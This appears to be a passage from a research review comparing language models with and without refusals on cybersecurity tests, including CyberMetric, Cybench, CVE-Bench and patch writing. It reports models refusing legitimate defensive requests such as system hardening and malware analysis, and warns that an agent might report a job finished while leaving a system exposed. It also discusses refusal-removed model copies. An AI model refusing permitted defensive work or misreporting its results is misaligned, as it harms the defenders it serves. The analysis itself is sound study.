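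Safeguards caused some of this gap. In one challenge, Nova Premier outlined a suitable attack, but a content filter stopped it before it could write the code. In several cryptographic puzzles, it described the right approach but never carried out the calculation. The team thinks this probably reflects caution from safety training, but a lack of skill would explain it equally well.

Repeating the challenges with the safeguards off would help settle this. METR, which evaluates AI models, recommended the same for some of Amazon's tests of AI research ability, which were also run with filters on.

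A later Amazon model, Nova 2.0 Lite, shows a similar pattern. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored above 85% on CyberMetric, level with or slightly above earlier Amazon models. On Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag challenges, it improved on Nova 1.0 Pro by 7.5%, which probably means three more challenges out of 40. Most of the gain came from easy challenges. In a harder one, it identified the flaw but didn't produce a working exploit.

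Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, tested four models on the first 4,500 questions of the large CyberMetric and on two sets of hacking challenges. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes two of the models, alias0 and alias1. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | CyberMetric | Basic challenges | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89 | 67 | 31 |
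| alias0 | 88 | 67 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 58 | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 45 | 10 |

Qwen3-32B and alias1 scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but alias1 solved three times as many Cybench challenges. The table doesn't show how many attempts ended in refusals, so it's unclear how much of the Cybench gap is due to refusals and how much to a lack of ability.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 87.83% of multiple-choice questions about capture-the-flag challenges but solved only 19.5% of the challenges themselves. When it could look up relevant material, it solved 36.5%. The survey concludes that the main difficulty is applying knowledge, not storing it. But looking things up nearly doubled the success rate, so GPT-4o probably also lacked some facts or couldn't recall them without a reminder.

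Newer models can also be strong at practical tasks, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in Moonshot's test. But even if a model's knowledge score stays about the same after its refusals are removed, its performance on practical tasks may still change.

### How task scores change when knowledge doesn't

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line and reading the results before deciding what to do next. To complete a task, it has to accept it, give its tools valid commands, finish before it reaches its limit on steps, and solve the security problem itself. If these are roughly independent, its expected score is

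$$\text{score} = a \cdot t \cdot f \cdot s,$$

where $a$ is the chance that it accepts the task, $t$ that it uses its tools correctly, $f$ that it finishes, and $s$ that it solves the problem if nothing else goes wrong. Security knowledge mainly affects $s$.

Take an invented agent with $a = 0.95$, $t = 0.90$, $f = 0.80$ and $s = 0.40$. Its expected score is about 27%. Suppose that removing its refusals raises $a$ to 1 but also makes it worse at following a command format, so that $t$ falls to 0.60. The new score is

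$$1 \times 0.60 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \approx 19\%.$$

The agent knows as much as before and never refuses, yet it completes fewer tasks.

Partial effort is harder to detect than a refusal. An agent may read the right file, write a plausible report and stop without testing its claim. Safety training could cause this, but so could poor planning. The software that connects the model to its tools also affects results. In contests where agents attack and defend systems at the same time, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that results varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the combination of model and agent software.

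### Finding and repairing flaws in code

In *Beyond Refusal*, Li and colleagues tested defensive code analysis without agents. They compared each of two models, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, with a refusal-removed version published by a third party. Both versions of each model ran with the same settings.

The models had to decide whether code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness and point to the faulty line. The Gemma pair also wrote patches. Each request came in three wordings. The first was a neutral code review, the second added that the user had permission for an internal audit, and the third used professional security terms such as "exploitability".

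Separating coverage (the share of usable replies) from quality helps show where a difference in scores comes from. On the first three tasks, both Gemma versions gave usable answers at least 97% of the time, so refusals could not have changed their overall scores much.

For Qwen, removing refusals actually lowered coverage. When deciding whether code was vulnerable, the original gave usable answers 96.56% of the time and the altered version 91.67%. Yet the altered version had a slightly higher total score, 56.83% against 55.67%. Dividing the total by the coverage gives the accuracy of the usable answers:

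$$\frac{55.67}{96.56} \approx 57.7\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{56.83}{91.67} \approx 62.0\%.$$

The quality gap is more than four points, although the totals differ by only 1.2. Part of that gap could arise if the altered version's unusable replies were mostly on hard samples.

The wording of the request changed which version of Gemma was better at naming the type of weakness. The table shows the share of correct answers, in per cent:

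| Wording | Gemma, original | Gemma, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 23.00 | 18.00 |
| Permission stated | 17.25 | 18.75 |
| Security terms | 17.50 | 18.75 |

Each figure covers 400 replies. The original model gave fewer correct answers with each of the other two wordings than with neutral wording, and the two drops add up to 45. It gave only 32 unusable replies on this task across all three wordings, so at least 13 of the 45 lost answers were wrong rather than unusable.

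It isn't clear that safety training caused the wrong answers. In a separate test, the Gemma model with refusals removed also changed its answer for about 29% of the samples when the request included security terms. Some of the original model's wrong answers may come from the same general sensitivity to phrasing.

The refusal-removed version was better at finding the faulty line in both families. The altered Qwen named a correct line first in 6.95% of 2,100 attempts, compared with 4.10% for the original. It also did better under neutral wording, with 10.00% compared with 6.57%, so a reaction to security terms can't be the whole explanation. The altered Gemma scored 10.10% and the original 9.00%, a difference of 23 attempts that could be due to chance. All these rates are too low for a reviewer to rely on either version.

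The largest differences appeared when Gemma had to write patches for 59 flaws in Java programs. With three wordings of each request, each version made 177 attempts:

| Stage reached | Original | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch could be applied | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Program compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Flaw no longer triggered | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
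| Passed all checks | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The altered version produced about 3.6 times as many patches that compiled, because it gave 2.3 times as many usable patches and each usable patch was 1.6 times as likely to compile.

The original model wrote usable patches for 32 of the 59 flaws when the request was worded neutrally, 13 when the user said they had permission, and 8 when the request used security terms. The flaws were the same each time, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. Refusals are a likely cause, but the researchers also counted a reply as unusable if their program couldn't extract a patch from it.

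The advantage is much less certain for patches that fully work, because six successes against two is not a significant difference under McNemar's test, however the successes overlap. Under neutral wording, the original model fully repaired more flaws than the altered version in all three programming languages tested: two against one in Java, six against five in Python, and seven against four in C or C++. These differences could also be due to chance.

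### Agents with and without refusals

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* compares four original models with less restricted versions. Each version tried 30 small security tasks five times in an isolated environment. The tasks covered locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that it could be triggered, confirming that a patch worked, and writing a report.

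The researchers also gave every version 100 attempts at ordinary coding tasks. If safety training specifically held back security work, removing refusals should help with the security tasks but make little difference to ordinary coding. The table shows the share of successful attempts, in per cent, combining the two sets of coding tasks:

| Model | Security, original | Security, less restricted | Coding, original | Coding, less restricted |
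|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 | 10.7 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The less restricted Gemma models did better at security than the originals, but their advantage was larger in ordinary coding. The researchers found no refusals in the security runs of either version of the 31-billion-parameter model, so the less restricted version's gain can't come simply from agreeing to tasks that the original turned down.

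The original Gemma failed all 100 coding attempts, which is surprising because the same model wrote patches that compiled in the tests by Li and colleagues. It probably worked badly with this agent software.

A smaller experiment supports this in part, showing that formatting was a serious obstacle for the original model but not the only one. On ten of the security tasks, the researchers tried stricter software that accepted only commands in an exact format. All 50 of the original model's runs ended in tool failures, compared with one of the less restricted version's 50 runs. With more tolerant software, the original model had no tool failures but still solved no tasks. In one run from the full set, it read the right file and wrote a plausible report, but named the wrong function.

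Llama shows the opposite problem. Its less restricted version failed to use the tools properly in 124 of 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the original. Dombrowski and colleagues had removed refusals from the same Llama model without lowering its WMDP-Cyber score. The two altered copies came from different sources, so they may not have the same faults. But damage to tool use could easily go unnoticed on a multiple-choice test, where the model only has to answer with a letter.

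The difference for Qwen was eight successes against three, which could be due to chance. None of the Gemma versions managed to prove that a flaw could be triggered or to verify a patch, so the study provides little evidence about how refusals affect these harder tasks.

In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The two researchers are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Superagent Technologies, which paid part of the study's costs. Other companies provided computing and evaluation credits.

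They used two tests of practical skill. CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit known flaws in web applications. CyberGym asks for an input that crashes a flawed program but not the repaired one. These were the four main comparisons:

| Model and test | Tasks | Original solved | Refusal-removed solved | Difference, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 | −3.85 points (−12.82 to +3.85) |
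| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 | +1.67 points (−5.00 to +8.33) |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 | 0 points (−6.41 to +6.41) |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 | +11.67 points (+3.33 to +20.00) |

Only the last difference is statistically significant after correction for four comparisons ($p = 0.037$). The altered GLM solved 20 tasks that the original missed and missed six that the original solved. Even this result is fragile, because if the two versions had tied on one of those 20 tasks, the corrected $p$ would have been 0.059.

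When outside providers ran the same 120 CyberGym tasks, the ranking reversed, with the original GLM solving 69 and the altered version 56. The agent software, limits and grading differed, and Zabihi and Pelaseyed couldn't confirm that the providers had used the same copies of the models. The original's score rose from 22 in the researchers' own test to 69 in the providers' tests. That change is much larger than the altered version's 14-task lead in the researchers' test, so neither ranking is good evidence about refusal removal in general.

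To find refusals that might explain the altered versions' wins, the researchers looked at the 41 cases across all their own comparisons where the original failed and the altered version succeeded. The original reached its step limit in 18 of these cases, and the records showed no finish in 22. In the remaining case, it stopped after 37 calls to the model and submitted an answer that failed. None of these outcomes is in itself a refusal.

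They also had Kimi K3.1 Pro check excerpts from 650 runs of the original models, including those 41. It found no refusals, but it could easily have missed some. In 296 cases, the excerpts contained only instructions and a timeline of actions, with none of the agent's own prose. The researchers had selected passages partly by searching for set phrases, and no person checked the labels.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed also note that they ran each task only once per condition, that nobody had verified that the third-party copies refused less than the originals, and that the models may have seen some of the public flaws during training. They therefore don't conclude that refusals never occurred, or that removing refusals caused GLM's gain.

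### Refusals of legitimate defenders

Refusals are easier to find in single requests from defenders. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI studied 2,390 of these requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These are 2024 models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

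Models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (making a system harder to break into), 34.3% of those for malware analysis, 18.9% of those for incident response and none of those for log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

Stating that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned a defensive team, a competition or permission, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. These requests might have been more sensitive anyway, so the researchers had a model remove the signs of authorisation while keeping the technical task. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

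In one case, Llama refused a request that mentioned a try-out for a security competition, then answered a reworded version in full. This is direct evidence that the model withheld knowledge it had when it refused the original request.

The refusal rates come from a program that searches for set phrases and also counts vague or deflecting replies as refusals. In a check of 200 replies, the program marked 50% as refusals, while human readers marked 35%. The researchers therefore treat their published rates as upper limits.

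That may not be right for the overall rate of 12.2%. The program's agreement with the human readers was 80%, which means that it wrongly marked 35 replies and missed five real refusals. The check must have contained an unusually large share of marked replies, since the program marked half of them but only about an eighth of the full set. If the same error rates held in the full set, the true refusal rate would be

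$$0.122 \times 0.65 + 0.878 \times 0.05 \approx 12.3\%.$$

The false alarms and the missed refusals would almost cancel out, so the overall rate may not be too high. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed refusals.

Complaints about refusals have continued with newer models. Li and colleagues write that stronger safeguards in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, led it to refuse harmless work such as reading security materials and writing defensive code.

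When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may be unable to do either, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it has finished. Telling the agent that it has permission doesn't reliably help. When Zabihi and Pelaseyed told the models that the work was authorised and took place in an isolated environment, the original DeepSeek went from 17 to 24 successes on CVE-Bench, while each version of GLM fell from 23 to 21. All three changes were small enough to be chance.
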